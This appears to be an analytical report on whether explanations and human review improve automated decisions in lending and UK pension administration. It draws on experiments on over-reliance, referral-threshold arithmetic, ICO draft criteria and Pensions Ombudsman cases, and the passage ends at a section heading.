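European law requires firms to explain how a life insurance plan they recommend suits the customer's characteristics. *Questioning the ability of feature-based explanations to empower non-experts* (Bertrand, Eagan and Maxwell, 2023) tested such explanations in France with a simplified robo-adviser. Unlike the FCA's experiment, this one included a group that received no explanation. The explanations did not improve people's understanding or their ability to tell when to rely on the advice. More conversational explanations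 increased users' trust, sometimes to their detriment.

### Do reasons help a reviewer?

To measure whether a reviewer relies on software to the right degree, researchers record her opinion before she sees its advice. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) defines over-reliance as switching from a right answer to the software's wrong one, and under-reliance as keeping a wrong answer when the software's is right. If she and the software agree from the start, researchers cannot tell whether she would have followed its advice if they had disagreed.

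*Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) used this method with 306 people recruited online. Each participant judged ten loan applications, first alone and then with advice from an AI that was right 70% of the time. One group saw only the advice. The others could also explore the reasons for it, either on a dashboard or by talking to one of three chatbots.

| | Advice only | Dashboard | Three chatbots |
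|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI in the end | 74% | 86% | 85–89% |
| Final decision correct | 62% | 65% | 63–67% |
| Kept their own right answer when the AI was wrong | 57% | 29% | 11–26% |

The differences in accuracy were not statistically significant, and every group did worse on average than the AI alone would have. The 11% came from the chatbot that ran on GPT-4, a language model, and could answer questions in free text. Its users were also the worst at naming the factors the AI relied on, though they spent an average of 62 minutes on the study, compared with 22 for people who saw only the advice.

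These participants were not underwriters, and a professional with years of experience may be less likely to abandon a right answer. Better explanations may also avoid the problem. In *From Text to Trust* (2025), people predicted incomes and reoffending using analysis written by a language model. When the analysis was presented in one particular way, people gave the same answer as the wrong advice less often than people who had never seen the advice.

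Evidence from debt collection is more encouraging. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) found that people who checked whether court claims met the legal requirements were mostly more accurate with AI help, despite a slight tendency to follow it when it was wrong. This result covers AI help as a whole, so it doesn't show what the reasons contributed.

### Do people prefer better explanations, or better decisions?

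In *LLMs for Explainable Business Decision-Making*, Cheng, Wang and Ghose (2026) trained a small language model to decide American mortgage applications and explain its decisions. They asked people to compare its explanations with those from the same model before training. Three loan professionals each reviewed ten applications and preferred the trained model's version in 24 of the 30 comparisons. Members of the public, recruited online, preferred its customer letters in 78% of 536 comparisons. Their average ratings on a five-point scale rose from 3.7 to 4.1 for trustworthiness and from 3.7 to 4.4 for satisfaction.

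But the trained model also made better decisions. With the prompt for loan officers, it matched the lender's real decision in 84.5% of cases, up from 62.7% before training. In one example, the lender and the trained model both refused a loan that the untrained model approved. So some people may have preferred an explanation because it came with a more sensible decision. The professionals' ratings fit this, since they improved most on how appropriate the decision seemed.

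The last stage of training, for the customer letters, rewarded short words, short sentences and polite phrases. An earlier stage rewarded correct decisions, but neither stage directly checked whether the stated reasons had produced the decision. Cheng and colleagues accept that their study is no substitute for a large trial with real lending decisions. The study shows that people prefer these letters to the untrained model's, but it doesn't show that readers would notice a wrong refusal.

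### How trust rises without accuracy

Trusting a system means being willing to rely on it, while understanding it includes knowing when it is likely to be wrong. An explanation can easily increase trust without increasing understanding. Suppose a reviewer disagrees with the software about 20 claims, and the reviewer is right about ten of them and the software about the other ten.

| | Without reasons | With reasons |
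|---|---|---|
| Software right: she switches to its answer | 4 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Software wrong: she keeps her own answer | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Claims she gets right | 10 | 10 |
| Claims where she follows the software | 8 | 14 |

When the software gives reasons, the reviewer follows it much more often, but she makes no fewer mistakes overall. She corrects three more of her own mistakes and accepts three more of the software's. To improve her decisions, the reasons would have to be less convincing when the software is wrong than when it is right. Fluent writing makes this harder, because a language model can justify a wrong refusal as smoothly as a right one.

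He et al. think their participants had an "illusion of explanatory depth", the feeling of understanding something better than one does. Participants who thought they understood the AI better also tended to over-rely on it, but the experiment didn't directly test whether one caused the other.

Explanations can also protect trust after an algorithm makes a mistake. *Explainable AI and Adoption of Financial Algorithmic Advisors* (2021) describes a game in which people ran a lemonade stand for real money with advice from an algorithm. When the algorithm failed, people who had received fuller explanations were less likely to stop using it. Continuing to use it was probably sensible, because it was right about 90% of the time. If it had been wrong half the time, continuing would have cost them money, so whether the extra trust is good depends on the system's accuracy.

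### Is it enough that people can contest a decision?

One reply to these disappointing results is that they come from measuring the wrong thing. On this view, an explanation is worthwhile if it lets a member contest a decision, even if she doesn't understand the model or make better investment choices. The EU's top court said the right to an explanation exists mainly so that people can contest decisions.

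This is a good reason to discount the studies of investment advice, which measured mainly whether people followed a recommendation. It isn't a reason to discount the FCA's experiment, which asked people whether they would challenge a decision. Those who saw more of the algorithm's logic challenged fewer wrong decisions. But a challenge in the experiment took only one click, whereas a real member has to write a letter, find evidence and perhaps wait months. An explanation that names the missing document could therefore help her in ways the experiment didn't measure.

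Data on real complaints would be better evidence, but no published figures seem to compare appeals by people who received reasons with appeals by people who didn't. Belton and colleagues also note that little is known about whether explanations help people contest incorrect decisions.

Such figures would need careful reading, because the success rate of appeals can fall while the number of corrected decisions rises. Suppose a scheme refuses 1,000 claims and 100 of the refusals are wrong. With its old letter, 20 members appeal and 15 win. With a new letter that gives reasons, 100 appeal and 50 win. The success rate falls from 75% to 50%, but the new letter leads to 35 more corrections. The other 50 wrong refusals still stand, and the scheme will find them only if it rechecks refusals that nobody appealed.

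### What is missing for pensions

No published experiment appears to have given pension members the reasons for a decision about their benefits and measured whether they could find a mistake. None seems to have tested whether reasons help scheme administrators or trustees review a claim, either. The South Korean study is about pensions, but it tested investment advice on people aged 35 to 55. Customers in the French trial had an average age of 38, participants in the FCA's experiment had a median age of 38, and both studies took place online. These studies provide little evidence about whether an explanation would help an 80-year-old who receives a letter about an overpayment.

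For now, a pension scheme has to design its letters partly on evidence from credit. The FCA's results suggest putting dates of service and salary figures where members can compare them with their own papers, because people were best at spotting wrong data. The scheme should also put deliberate errors in sample letters and count how many readers find them. Asking members whether a letter is clear won't show whether they can spot mistakes, since the most confident people in the FCA's experiment were not the best at it.

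## How are complex cases passed to a person, and when does that person's involvement count?

A member who spots a mistake in a letter still needs someone to review the case, and many members won't spot it or won't ask. Schemes therefore have to pick out cases for review themselves, preferably before any money is transferred. A referral, which passes a case from the automated process to a person, can start in several ways. Whether it helps depends on what information the reviewer can see, how much time she has and whether she can change the outcome.

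### Five routes to a reviewer

An administrator can refer cases by type, for example by sending every ill-health claim to a person and letting software handle every change of address. This is simple and hard to bypass, but reviewers spend as much time on easy claims as on difficult ones. In one variant, software can approve a claim but only a person can refuse it.

A referral rule picks out cases with particular facts, such as a payment over £50,000, a missing certificate or two people claiming the same benefit. The Pensions Ombudsman's *PO-21507* quotes the Railways Pension Scheme's rule for lump sums payable on death. If the member had not named anyone, the administrator, RPMI, could pay a spouse, a dependent partner, children or a parent, in that order. RPMI had to refer all other cases, and "any cases of doubt", to a trustee committee. An auditor can easily check whether staff followed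 a rule like this, but the rule works only on facts that somebody has collected.

In referral by uncertainty, a model estimates the chance that a claim meets the scheme's test, and the software sends the claim to a person if the estimate is near 50%. An estimate of 52% is close to a guess, whereas the answer looks clear at 97% or 2%. A benefit calculator that applies fixed rules gives no such estimate, so the scheme has to rely on error rates from past audits.

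A random sample includes cases that look normal, so it can reveal errors that no rule or model has flagged. However, members outside the sample get no review.

Finally, the member can ask for a review, perhaps because she has information the scheme lacks. The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), a chapter of its draft guidance, calls this "human intervention". It happens after a solely automated decision, whereas "human involvement" happens before a decision takes effect and determines whether it was solely automated. The reviewer should have all the data the software used and consider any new evidence from the member. The organisation must respond within one month, or three if the request is complex. The ICO also advises organisations to monitor how often these reviews change the outcome, because frequent changes may mean the system is faulty.

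### How likely must an error be to justify a review?

Reviewing everything is slow and expensive, so a scheme needs a threshold. Let p be the chance that the automated decision is wrong, C the cost of a wrong decision, c the cost of a review and r the chance that the reviewer gets the case wrong. Without a review, errors cost p × C on average. With one, the scheme pays c and still risks a wrong decision, which makes c + r × C. A review is worthwhile when:

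p × C > c + r × C

Dividing both sides by C gives the threshold:

p > c/C + r

Suppose a wrong decision costs £2,000, a review costs £40 and reviewers err in 3% of cases. The threshold for review is then a 5% chance of an automated error, which is the cost of a review as a share of the cost of a wrong decision (2%) plus the reviewers' error rate (3%). Reviewing a case costs £100 on average, including the reviewers' errors. Leaving it alone costs £240 on average if the chance of an automated error is 12%, £100 if it is 5% and £20 if it is 1%.

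If 8% of 50,000 yearly cases exceed the threshold, the scheme has to review 4,000. At 30 minutes each, that takes 2,000 hours, which is the work of one full-time reviewer and part of another, and costs £160,000. Reviewing all 50,000 would take 25,000 hours and cost £2 million.

These numbers can change quickly. If a new employer joins the scheme with messy records, the share above the threshold might rise to 12%, or 6,000 cases. A manager who still has 2,000 hours must then cut each review to 20 minutes, let a queue build up or raise the threshold. A queue would hurt people with urgent claims most, so the scheme should also sort referred cases by urgency.

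### What the formula leaves out

The formula assumes that a reviewer is equally likely to err on every case, but a case that is hard for software may also be hard for a person. If reviewers get 10% of the referred cases wrong, the threshold rises to 12%. A scheme should therefore measure r on the cases it refers.

A reviewer who sees the software's answer also doesn't start afresh. Suppose she corrects a share a of its errors and spoils a share b of its correct decisions. The benefit of a review is p × a × C, and its cost is c + (1 − p) × b × C. The threshold becomes:

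p > (c/C + b) ÷ (a + b)

If the reviewer corrects 70% of errors and wrongly changes 1% of correct decisions, the threshold for referral is 3 ÷ 71, or about 4%. If automation bias reduces the first figure to 20%, the threshold rises to 3 ÷ 21, or about 14%, and most referrals of moderately doubtful cases waste money. Improving the review would usually make more sense than referring fewer cases.

Harm that nobody can repay is harder to include in the formula. A scheme can set C at £60,000 for a transfer that would wipe out someone's savings, which lowers the threshold in the second example from about 4% to 1.5%. But the harm caused when a payment arrives after a member's death has no obvious monetary value. The two kinds of mistake also need separate values, since wrongly releasing a transfer might cost £60,000 and wrongly delaying it £200. The formula also gives no value to being heard, and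 a member with a legal right to a review keeps that right however low the chance of an error in her case.

The model's confidence can also be badly calibrated, meaning that its estimated chances of error don't match how often it is wrong. Suppose the scheme checks 400 cases that the model gave a 3% chance of error. It should find about 12 mistakes, but if it finds 32, the true rate is about 8%, and all these cases should have gone to a reviewer under the 5% threshold. This is one reason to keep checking a random sample even when the other referral methods seem to work. A model can also give a wrong answer with a low estimated chance of error when someone's circumstances don't fit the form, because it lacks the information that would raise the estimate.

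### How several people handle one loan in Germany

The best available description of such a process is in *Crediting Humans* (Züger, Mahlow and colleagues, 2025), which maps who does what in decisions on German consumer loans of up to about €1 million. The study draws on a literature review, a roundtable with 13 experts and 13 interviews with 19 people. Ten of the interviewees worked for lenders, and the others included debt counsellors, a financial researcher, and staff of the financial supervisor and the credit agency Schufa.

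The lender's software combines the bank's own data with an outside credit score and shows a traffic light. Green means the front-desk adviser should generally approve the loan, and red means the adviser should reject it. Yellow means the software has no clear recommendation, so the adviser contacts a risk analyst, who looks at further criteria and decides largely independently. The software follows rules set by management and doesn't use machine learning.

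Many other people influence the outcome. Managers choose the lending rules, IT staff put them into code, auditors check the process, and the credit agency supplies a score. An applicant's mistake on the form can also lead to a refusal. Front-desk advisers help people complete the form, but those who apply online may have nobody to ask.

Some advisers took cases out of the automated process. One described a man who had accepted severance pay shortly before retirement. His pension would start in ten months and the severance pay would easily cover the gap, but the software treated him as having no income. Another recalled approving a home loan by hand for parents on parental leave.

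Züger and colleagues compare these tasks with nine roles for humans in automated systems, which the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof and two co-authors set out in 2023. One person can have several roles. The examples below apply these roles to pensions.

| Role | Purpose | Pension example |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective | Fix errors, bias or results that don't suit the situation | Notice that software misread a doctor's letter |
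| Resilience | Take over or stop the system when it fails | Pay pensions by hand during an outage |
| Justificatory | Give reasons that make the decision legitimate | Explain why the medical evidence falls short |
| Dignitary | Protect the dignity of the person affected | Listen to a claimant before refusing her |
| Accountability | Give others someone to hold responsible | Sign the decision and answer for it |
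| Stand-in | Represent human values, or show that something has been done | Sit on a panel so that the scheme can say a person took part |
| Friction | Slow the process down | Hold a transfer for a day |
| "Warm body" | Preserve a human job | Keep a post that software could replace |
| Interface | Help people use the system | Help a member fill in a claim form |

The study adds a "special case handling role" for people like the adviser with the severance case, who recognise that the software can't deal with someone's situation and handle it another way. It also extends the resilience role to the yellow light, where the software hands a case over because it is uncertain rather than because it has broken down. The special-case role overlaps with the corrective role, which already includes adjusting a result to a particular situation. It is still useful, because staff may be allowed to change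 a score without being allowed to ignore the form.

The study describes how people work but doesn't measure whether their decisions were better. Many of those who praised human judgement were talking about their own profession. One adviser also described poor judgement by colleagues, who rejected a sound business customer because the bank had once lost money on another borrower in the same sector.

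### Ill-health retirement

Pension schemes also have cases that don't fit the form, such as the care worker with multiple sclerosis whose chance of never returning to work was put at 38% by software. A reviewer who phones her employer might learn that it had moved her from lifting patients to answering the phone, in which case her recent attendance shows little about whether she can do her own job. The reviewer can also ask which treatments she hasn't tried and whether the doctor had seen her latest scan.

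Pensions Age's *TPO upholds ill-health retirement pension processing complaint* reports that Laurus Trust ended Ms L's employment in August 2022 because of ill health but refused her an ill-health pension, since an independent doctor thought she didn't meet the medical criteria. She objected that the doctor had too little evidence about her long-standing conditions. A third doctor eventually found that she qualified, and the trust backdated her pension to September 2022. The Pensions Ombudsman ruled that the trust itself had to decide whether she met the criteria and could not delegate that decision to a doctor. By the same reasoning, an employer could hardly delegate it to an automated score.

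The file may also not show that a case is urgent. Allen & Overy's *Pensions in dispute* (2021) describes Mr N, who told his employer that he was terminally ill and wanted to exchange his pension for a lump sum. He and his employer did not expressly discuss how long he was likely to live. The medical appointments and paperwork took about four months, and he died about ten days after the scheme's medical adviser confirmed that he was entitled to the money. A person taking the first call could have asked about his life expectancy and moved his claim to the front of the queue.

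### Death benefits with rival claimants

Trustees often have to choose between relatives after a death. The Isle of Man Government's *Discretionary decisions* describes the typical dispute as between a spouse or former spouse and a new partner, with children from both relationships. Software can list the people named in the file, but the person with the strongest claim may not be among them.

In the railway case, Mr R died in December 2014 without naming anyone to receive his lump sum. His sister declared that he had no children and that she knew of nobody else entitled to the money. Two days later, RPMI approved a payment of £213,949 to her. Under the scheme's guidance, RPMI should have contacted Mr R's immediate work colleagues, but it hadn't done so. Later enquiries found that a colleague had mentioned a child, and that the employer's Christmas voucher scheme named a 12-year-old girl,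 Miss CS, who understood that Mr R was her father.

The Pensions Ombudsman held that RPMI's decision was void because RPMI had acted outside its authority. A sister wasn't on the list of relatives it could pay, so even a simple program applying the rule strictly would have referred the case. But the committee would have known of only one claimant if nobody had called his colleagues. The scheme therefore needed both the rule to refer the case and a person to make enquiries.

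In another case, an administrator paid £61,514 to a member's son who falsely claimed to be the only surviving child, when there were four. The administrator had obtained his birth certificate, which proved that he was the member's son but not that he was the only surviving child. According to Addleshaw Goddard's *Ombudsman upholds complaint where death benefit decision based on fraudulent statement*, the Deputy Ombudsman accepted that schemes can make fewer enquiries when the sum is small, but suggested extra checks where a sole claimant supplies unverified information. The administrator had to decide again as if it had not already paid the son. An automated identity check would not have prevented this fraud, because his identity was genuine.

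Documents can also distract trustees from the question they have to answer. LexisNexis' *Pensions Ombudsman* (2025) summarises a 2025 decision in which a trustee gave too much weight to a member's will when it should have assessed who had depended on him financially. Dalriada Trustees' *Lump sum death benefits and trustee discretions* also warns trustees not to treat a nomination form as binding. A reviewer can ask who paid the rent, who lived in the house and whether the member signed the form before or after a divorce.

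### Transfers, vulnerable members and default plans

Suppose software flags a £60,000 transfer because the new scheme invests overseas. A reviewer can phone the member and ask how he heard about the scheme, who filled in the form and what he thinks he is buying. He may explain that it is his new employer's scheme and holds foreign shares, or he may say that a helpful man called him last week and that the offer ends on Friday. Fraudsters coach people to give the right answers, so the reviewer should ask open questions and not just repeat the questions on the form.

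Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025), in *AI and Human Oversight*, suggest matching oversight to risk. Their example of a task where people can monitor the system and step in occasionally is financial fraud detection. Occasional intervention suits card payments, which a bank can often refund, but not pension transfers, because a scheme can rarely recover the money.

Vulnerable members are harder to find, because vulnerability depends on circumstances that may be new or private. Suppose a 79-year-old widow asks to withdraw £20,000. Her password, signature and bank details are correct. On the phone, the reviewer hears a man telling her what to say, or learns that she thinks she needs the money to claim a prize. Software can refer withdrawals that follow a bereavement or a change of bank account, but some vulnerable people will show neither sign. Any employee who speaks to members should therefore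 be able to refer a case. The reviewer also has to avoid being overprotective, since English law presumes that adults can make their own decisions, including unwise ones.

The UK's new pensions legislation provides for default retirement plans, which give members of defined contribution schemes an income without requiring them to design it. Members can choose something else, but many probably won't. Software could sort them by age and pot size, and place a 66-year-old woman with £45,000 in a plan that later buys an annuity. A conversation with her might reveal a large pension elsewhere, expensive debts, or a heart condition that would entitle her to a higher annuity income. The scheme can't interview everyone, so it should concentrate on members about to take a step they can't reverse. Staff also have to be careful, because recommending a particular product to a member could count as regulated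 financial advice.

### What a member can do if the reviewer says no

Most British occupational schemes must have an internal dispute resolution procedure. The member complains in writing, and someone appointed under the procedure reconsiders the decision. The procedure has one or two stages, depending on the scheme. The Pensions Regulator generally expects a decision within four months. The procedure covers any decision the scheme makes, so a member can use it without knowing whether software was involved.

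A pension scheme shouldn't use its internal dispute procedure as the only route for challenging solely automated decisions, because the procedure could take longer than the one month allowed by data protection law. The scheme could instead have a person check the decision within the month and keep the internal procedure for members who still disagree.

A second review helps only if it considers the case afresh. At the first stage of Ms L's complaint, her employer repeated its refusal. At the second stage, the Greater Manchester Pension Fund found that the employer should have made sure the doctor considered all the medical evidence, and the fund sent the case back. Miss CS's complaint also failed at the first stage, where the trustee found nothing wrong with RPMI's process. At the second stage, the trustee collected more evidence and considered the whole case again. It concluded that the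 evidence did not show Mr R was her biological father, and confirmed the payment to his sister.

The Pensions Ombudsman's *Common topics factsheet* (2022) tells members to complain first to whoever is at fault, and to go to the Ombudsman if they are unhappy with the reply or have had none after eight weeks. The service is free, and its rulings bind both sides unless a court overturns them on a point of law.

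The Ombudsman examines how the scheme decided and doesn't obtain new medical reports. The Isle of Man Government's *Ill health* sets out the test, which asks whether the decision-makers:

- applied the right ill-health rule
- obtained and considered appropriate evidence
- asked the correct question
- avoided a conclusion that no reasonable trustees could have reached

A scheme that relied on the care worker's score would probably fail this test if it never considered whether she was permanently unable to do her own job. But it could still pass if it weighed the medical evidence badly, as long as a reasonable trustee might have reached the same conclusion.

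Winning a complaint may therefore change little. The Ombudsman partly upheld Miss CS's complaint in July 2021, more than six years after the payment, but let the trustee's second decision stand. In a case that Dalriada Trustees describe, the trustees had not properly exercised their discretion, but the Ombudsman saw no point in sending the decision back because the outcome would be the same. The claimant, Mr Y, received £500 for distress and inconvenience. Members need the first reviewer to do the job well, because these later stages are slow and limited.

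### The British regulator's draft criteria

The law also has to decide whether that first review was real. The SCHUFA ruling showed that a score can be the decision even when a bank formally makes it. In Britain, the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) proposes five criteria for meaningful human involvement. The person should:

- review the decision at a point where this can affect the outcome
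- be able to influence the outcome
- have the discretion and authority to change it
- have the training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limits and risks
- take into account the relevant data and factors behind the decision

The criteria apply to every decision, not just a sample, and the organisation should record what the reviewer did. Designing the system or entering the data doesn't count as involvement in the decision.

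The rules apply only if software made a "decision". Under the draft, this requires some evaluation or analysis of personal information, and a system that merely applies a rule set by a person may not be making its own decision. That could exclude a simple benefit calculator, and perhaps a default plan that depends only on age. Relying on this would be risky for a scheme, because the draft's example is about which payment cards a shop accepts, which is very different from a decision about someone's income for life.

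Three hypothetical reviewers handle ill-health claims, and all of them act before the letter goes out. The first clears 60 cases an hour. The second sees only the software's score. The third reads the whole file but needs her manager's permission to depart from the score.

| Criterion | 60 cases an hour | Sees only the score | Needs permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews in time to affect the outcome | In form only | In form only | Yes |
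| Can influence the outcome | Yes | Yes, but without evidence | Only through the manager |
| Has authority to change it | Yes | Yes | No |
| Understands the system | Depends on training | Depends on training | Depends on training |
| Considers the relevant data | No | No | Yes |

The ICO sets no minimum review time. A minute may be enough to compare one date with a birth certificate, but not to read an ill-health file. At 30 minutes each, 60 claims would take 30 hours. Asking the reviewer to be more careful wouldn't give her that time, so the scheme has to hire more people or send her fewer cases.

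The reviewer who sees only the score also needs the medical reports and the scheme's rule. Ideally, she would form her own view before seeing the score. A chart of the factors behind the score would help her understand the software but not the claim.

The last arrangement is the hardest to judge. If the manager reads the file whenever the reviewer disagrees with the software, and often grants permission, together they may provide meaningful involvement. If the manager nearly always denies it, the software has effectively decided. Even with a sympathetic manager, the reviewer has an incentive to agree, because rejecting the score requires a conversation while following it takes one click. Züger and colleagues list fear of consequences among the reasons staff may be less willing to depart from a recommendation. A scheme seeking a second opinion could require one for every refusal, whether or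 not the software recommended refusing.

### How could a scheme prove that its reviews are real?

Training may be a problem in all three arrangements. In the German study, even staff who worked closely with the lending software called it AI, while managers explained that it followed fixed rules. Staff who don't know what kind of system they are using will struggle to judge its limits.

Surveys can't show how many organisations would meet the draft criteria. In government research cited by the ICO, 84% of organisations using AI said they checked its outputs, and 67% said they did so significantly. But a firm could truthfully say it checks outputs even if its reviewer clears 60 cases an hour.

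A low override rate doesn't show whether reviewers are exercising judgement either, since they should rarely disagree with a very accurate system. *A human in the loop*, an article by Durkin, an actuary at the consultancy LCP, suggests checking whether reviewers spot known errors in test cases. A scheme could plant 20 wrong recommendations among the files, and stop any that reviewers approve before they affect a member. A reviewer is clearly exercising judgement if they catch 17 of these, but not if they catch only two. The scheme could also use the results to estimate a, the share of errors its reviewers correct, for the threshold formula.

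The criteria could still change. The ICO's *Technology* page lists the final guidance as due in winter 2026. Privacy Laws & Business' *UK Report November 2026* (2026) reports that a new Information Commission has replaced the ICO. In *The ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (2026), Arnold & Porter expects that courts will have to take the planned statutory code into account in relevant cases.

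### What the member loses when a person is involved

The four British safeguards cover only solely automated decisions, so a scheme that makes human involvement in its reviews meaningful has fewer special duties to the people it refuses, though they keep their right to complain.

In *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*, Huq (2026) argues that an older duty partly fills this gap for public authorities. In the *Tameside* case in the 1970s, a minister ordered a council to go ahead with replacing its grammar schools without finding out whether the council could select pupils if teachers refused to help. Lord Diplock held that a decision-maker must ask the right question and take reasonable steps to get the information needed to answer it. In Huq's view, an official who relies heavily on AI must inquire into both the facts of the case and whether the system is suitable and reliable.

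Courts intervene only if no reasonable authority could have thought its inquiries sufficient, not merely because further inquiries would have been sensible. The legal scholar Paul Craig questions whether this standard is strict enough for AI and suggests closer scrutiny where important interests are at risk. Huq thinks the existing standard is adequate, because information about a system becomes essential once an official depends on it.

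This duty could matter for state pensions and public-sector schemes. An official who relies heavily on a score of 38% should at least know how often similar scores have been wrong. Private trustees aren't public authorities, but they have to consider relevant matters, and the reliability of a score that shapes their decision is surely one of them.

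## Does human review make the decisions better?

A review can meet all five of the ICO's draft criteria and still do harm, because a reviewer who can correct the software's mistakes can also reverse its right decisions. Whether review helps depends on how often the reviewer does each. Researchers have tested this with lenders, bankers and personnel staff, but apparently not with people who decide pension claims.

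### The arithmetic of an override

Suppose software makes 1,000 yes-or-no decisions and gets 50 of them wrong. A reviewer reverses 40% of the wrong decisions and 3% of the right ones.

| | Software wrong | Software right |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions | 50 | 950 |
| Reviewer reverses | 20 | about 29 |
| Reviewer leaves alone | 30 | about 921 |

The reviewer corrects 20 errors but introduces about 29, so the total rises from 50 to about 59. She is 13 times as likely to reverse a wrong decision as a right one, but she sees 19 right decisions for every wrong one, so even a low rate of mistaken reversals adds more errors than she corrects.

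Let p be the share of decisions the software gets wrong, a the share of those errors the reviewer corrects, and b the share of right decisions she spoils. Review reduces the number of errors when:

p × a > (1 − p) × b

This is the earlier threshold for referring a case, but without the cost of the reviewer's time. The reviewer in the example helps only if the software is wrong in more than about 7% of cases. At an error rate of 10%, she would correct 40 errors and introduce 27, but at 1% she would correct four and introduce about 30. A reviewer who improved on the decisions of a scheme's old software may therefore make decisions worse when the scheme buys better software, even if she works in the same way.

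For yes-or-no decisions, the condition also means more than half of her overrides must be right. In the example, only 20 of 49 are. A scheme can check this fairly easily, because it only has to re-examine the overrides. But the calculation counts all errors equally, even though some pension errors do far more damage than others.

### The European Commission's experiment

In *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission tested human oversight. In Italy and Germany, they asked 705 bankers to choose whom to lend to and 706 personnel staff to choose whom to hire.

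The applicants were 528 members of the public who had already done two tasks. In the first, used for the hiring decisions, they added up sets of four numbers for five minutes. In the second, used for the lending decisions, each received a loan of 100 points, which grew to 300, and chose how much to repay. Each professional saw 12 pairs of applicants and picked one from each pair, knowing their gender, age, nationality, education, income and interview score. The professionals earned more if the applicants they chose had repaid more or done more sums.

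A third of the professionals had no help. The rest saw grades from one of two AI systems, and the researchers told them which kind. The "generic" AI used all six characteristics and strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The "fair" AI did not use gender or nationality.

| | Lending: points repaid | Hiring: sums completed |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 109.1 | 59.1 |
| Generic AI: applicants people chose | 109.8 | 59.9 |
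| Generic AI: applicants it recommended | 119.8 | 64.8 |
| Fair AI: applicants people chose | 107.2 | 59.9 |
| Fair AI: applicants it recommended | 114.9 | 61.2 |

Access to AI did not improve people's choices in either job, although they would have done better by following it. Even when the AI rated one applicant two grades above the other, people chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, barely above chance. They were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the generic one. The AI's advantage over people is probably exaggerated, because the researchers trained it on data from the same 528 applicants and had no separate test set.

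People mostly ignored the advice, but it still affected whom they chose. Without AI, participants as a whole tended to favour women and Germans. The bankers among them showed no bias by gender, nationality or age and gave more weight to income. With the fair AI, the gender bias disappeared, but German participants remained biased against Italians. The generic AI made people less likely to choose Italians.

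Accounts of the generic AI's effect on gender bias differ. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, a conference paper on the same experiment by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, says that the AI turned the preference for women into discrimination against them. The full report's detailed analysis instead finds that the AI reduced the overall preference for women, and reversed it among male participants. Both publications combine the two professions when describing AI's effect on bias, so they do not show how much of the effect occurred in lending.

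The experiment is good evidence that putting a professional in charge does not remove discrimination from a system's advice, but weaker evidence about whether underwriters can catch a credit model's mistakes. The professionals and the AI had the same six facts about strangers playing an unfamiliar game, and without AI the professionals did no better than chance. They couldn't phone an applicant or ask for another document, so they had little information to add to the AI's.

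### When do lenders improve on a model?

*The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (2019) reports an earlier online experiment in which people were also poor at judging when to rely on a score. Ben Green and Yiling Chen asked participants to predict the risk posed by loan applicants and criminal defendants with help from a risk score. Participants could not tell how accurate the score or their own predictions were, and they did not adjust how much they relied on the score to how well it performed. But they were members of the public, and they couldn't investigate the applicants either.

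Costello, Down and Mehta (2019), in *Machine + Man*, studied 428 suppliers that knew their business customers and let them pay later. The suppliers used credit limits recommended by a neural network. In December 2018 the researchers gave a random half of the suppliers a slider for adjusting each customer's limit to reflect the supplier's "expertise and private information". These suppliers made many small cuts and fewer large increases, and the slider did not change the total amount they lent.

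Over the next two months, late payments fell 13% more among lenders with the slider than among those without it, and borrowers' scores from another credit agency improved by two to three points more on a scale of 0 to 100. But these gains came only from borrowers that were private firms with neither public accounts nor a social media presence. For other borrowers, the lenders with the slider did no better than the rest. They did worse where many lenders were competing for the same customer, perhaps because they were accepting more risk to win sales.

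The random assignment makes this unusually strong evidence that discretion can help. However, lenders without the slider could sometimes depart from the model too, so the experiment compared more discretion with less. Costello and colleagues did not register their analysis in advance, and Costello sat on the scoring company's advisory board. The model is also about eight years old, and a newer one might already use some of the information that lenders added.

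Slides for *Rise of the Machines* describe an experiment comparing fully automated lending with human lending at one of the ten largest American car lenders. The published version reports that algorithmic underwriting produced 10.2% higher profits and 6.8% lower default rates than the human process. The two performed similarly on simple, low-risk loans, but on riskier and more complex loans, human performance fell sharply while the algorithm's stayed fairly stable. The experiment compared two complete processes, so it does not show whether human review would have improved the algorithm's decisions.

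People helped with obscure companies but struggled with complex car loans, probably because the cases were difficult for different reasons. In a complex car loan, an underwriter has to combine many facts that are already in the file, which software does well. With an obscure company, the file may lack a useful fact that the lender knows from dealing with the customer.

A more recent study of a Chinese small-business lender, *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), fits this explanation. Loan officers added more profit beyond the AI's recommendations when they used more "soft" information, which is hard to reduce to figures, and less when their own interests could conflict with the lender's. According to a presentation of the study, *The value of Man in AI and Man*, the lender had people make the decisions until 2020, used AI alone from 2021, and brought loan officers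 back in mid-2023. It did not assign these methods at random, so the study is weaker evidence of cause and effect than Costello and colleagues' experiment.

Evidence from medicine is consistent with this. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) found that AI predictions did not improve radiologists' average performance, but information about the patient's circumstances did.

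Reviewers may also help by noticing contradictions in the model's reasons. Wang, Zhang and Lu (2025) ran a field experiment with professional loan evaluators, reported in *The Power of Disagreement*. Lu said in an interview for ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) that the model was already very accurate and that the gains came from a few well-chosen overrides. Evaluators who saw the model's main reasons did not override it much more often, but they chose better cases. They approved more good borrowers whom the model would have refused, without a significant rise in bad loans. Too much disagreement made decisions worse, as the override arithmetic predicts.

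Lu and Zhang's *1 + 1 > 2?* reports another field experiment, at an Asian microloan company. Evaluators made better decisions and showed less gender bias when they had both extensive information and the machine's explanations. This result is more encouraging than those of the online experiments on explanations, possibly because the evaluators had relevant experience and more information to check the explanations against.

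For pensions, these findings suggest that schemes should refer a case for human review when the file may lack an important fact, not just because the calculation is complicated. A calculator can handle five periods of part-time service better than a person can if the dates are right, but it cannot find out that a claimant's employer moved her to lighter work if the file doesn't mention it.

### The average over hundreds of experiments

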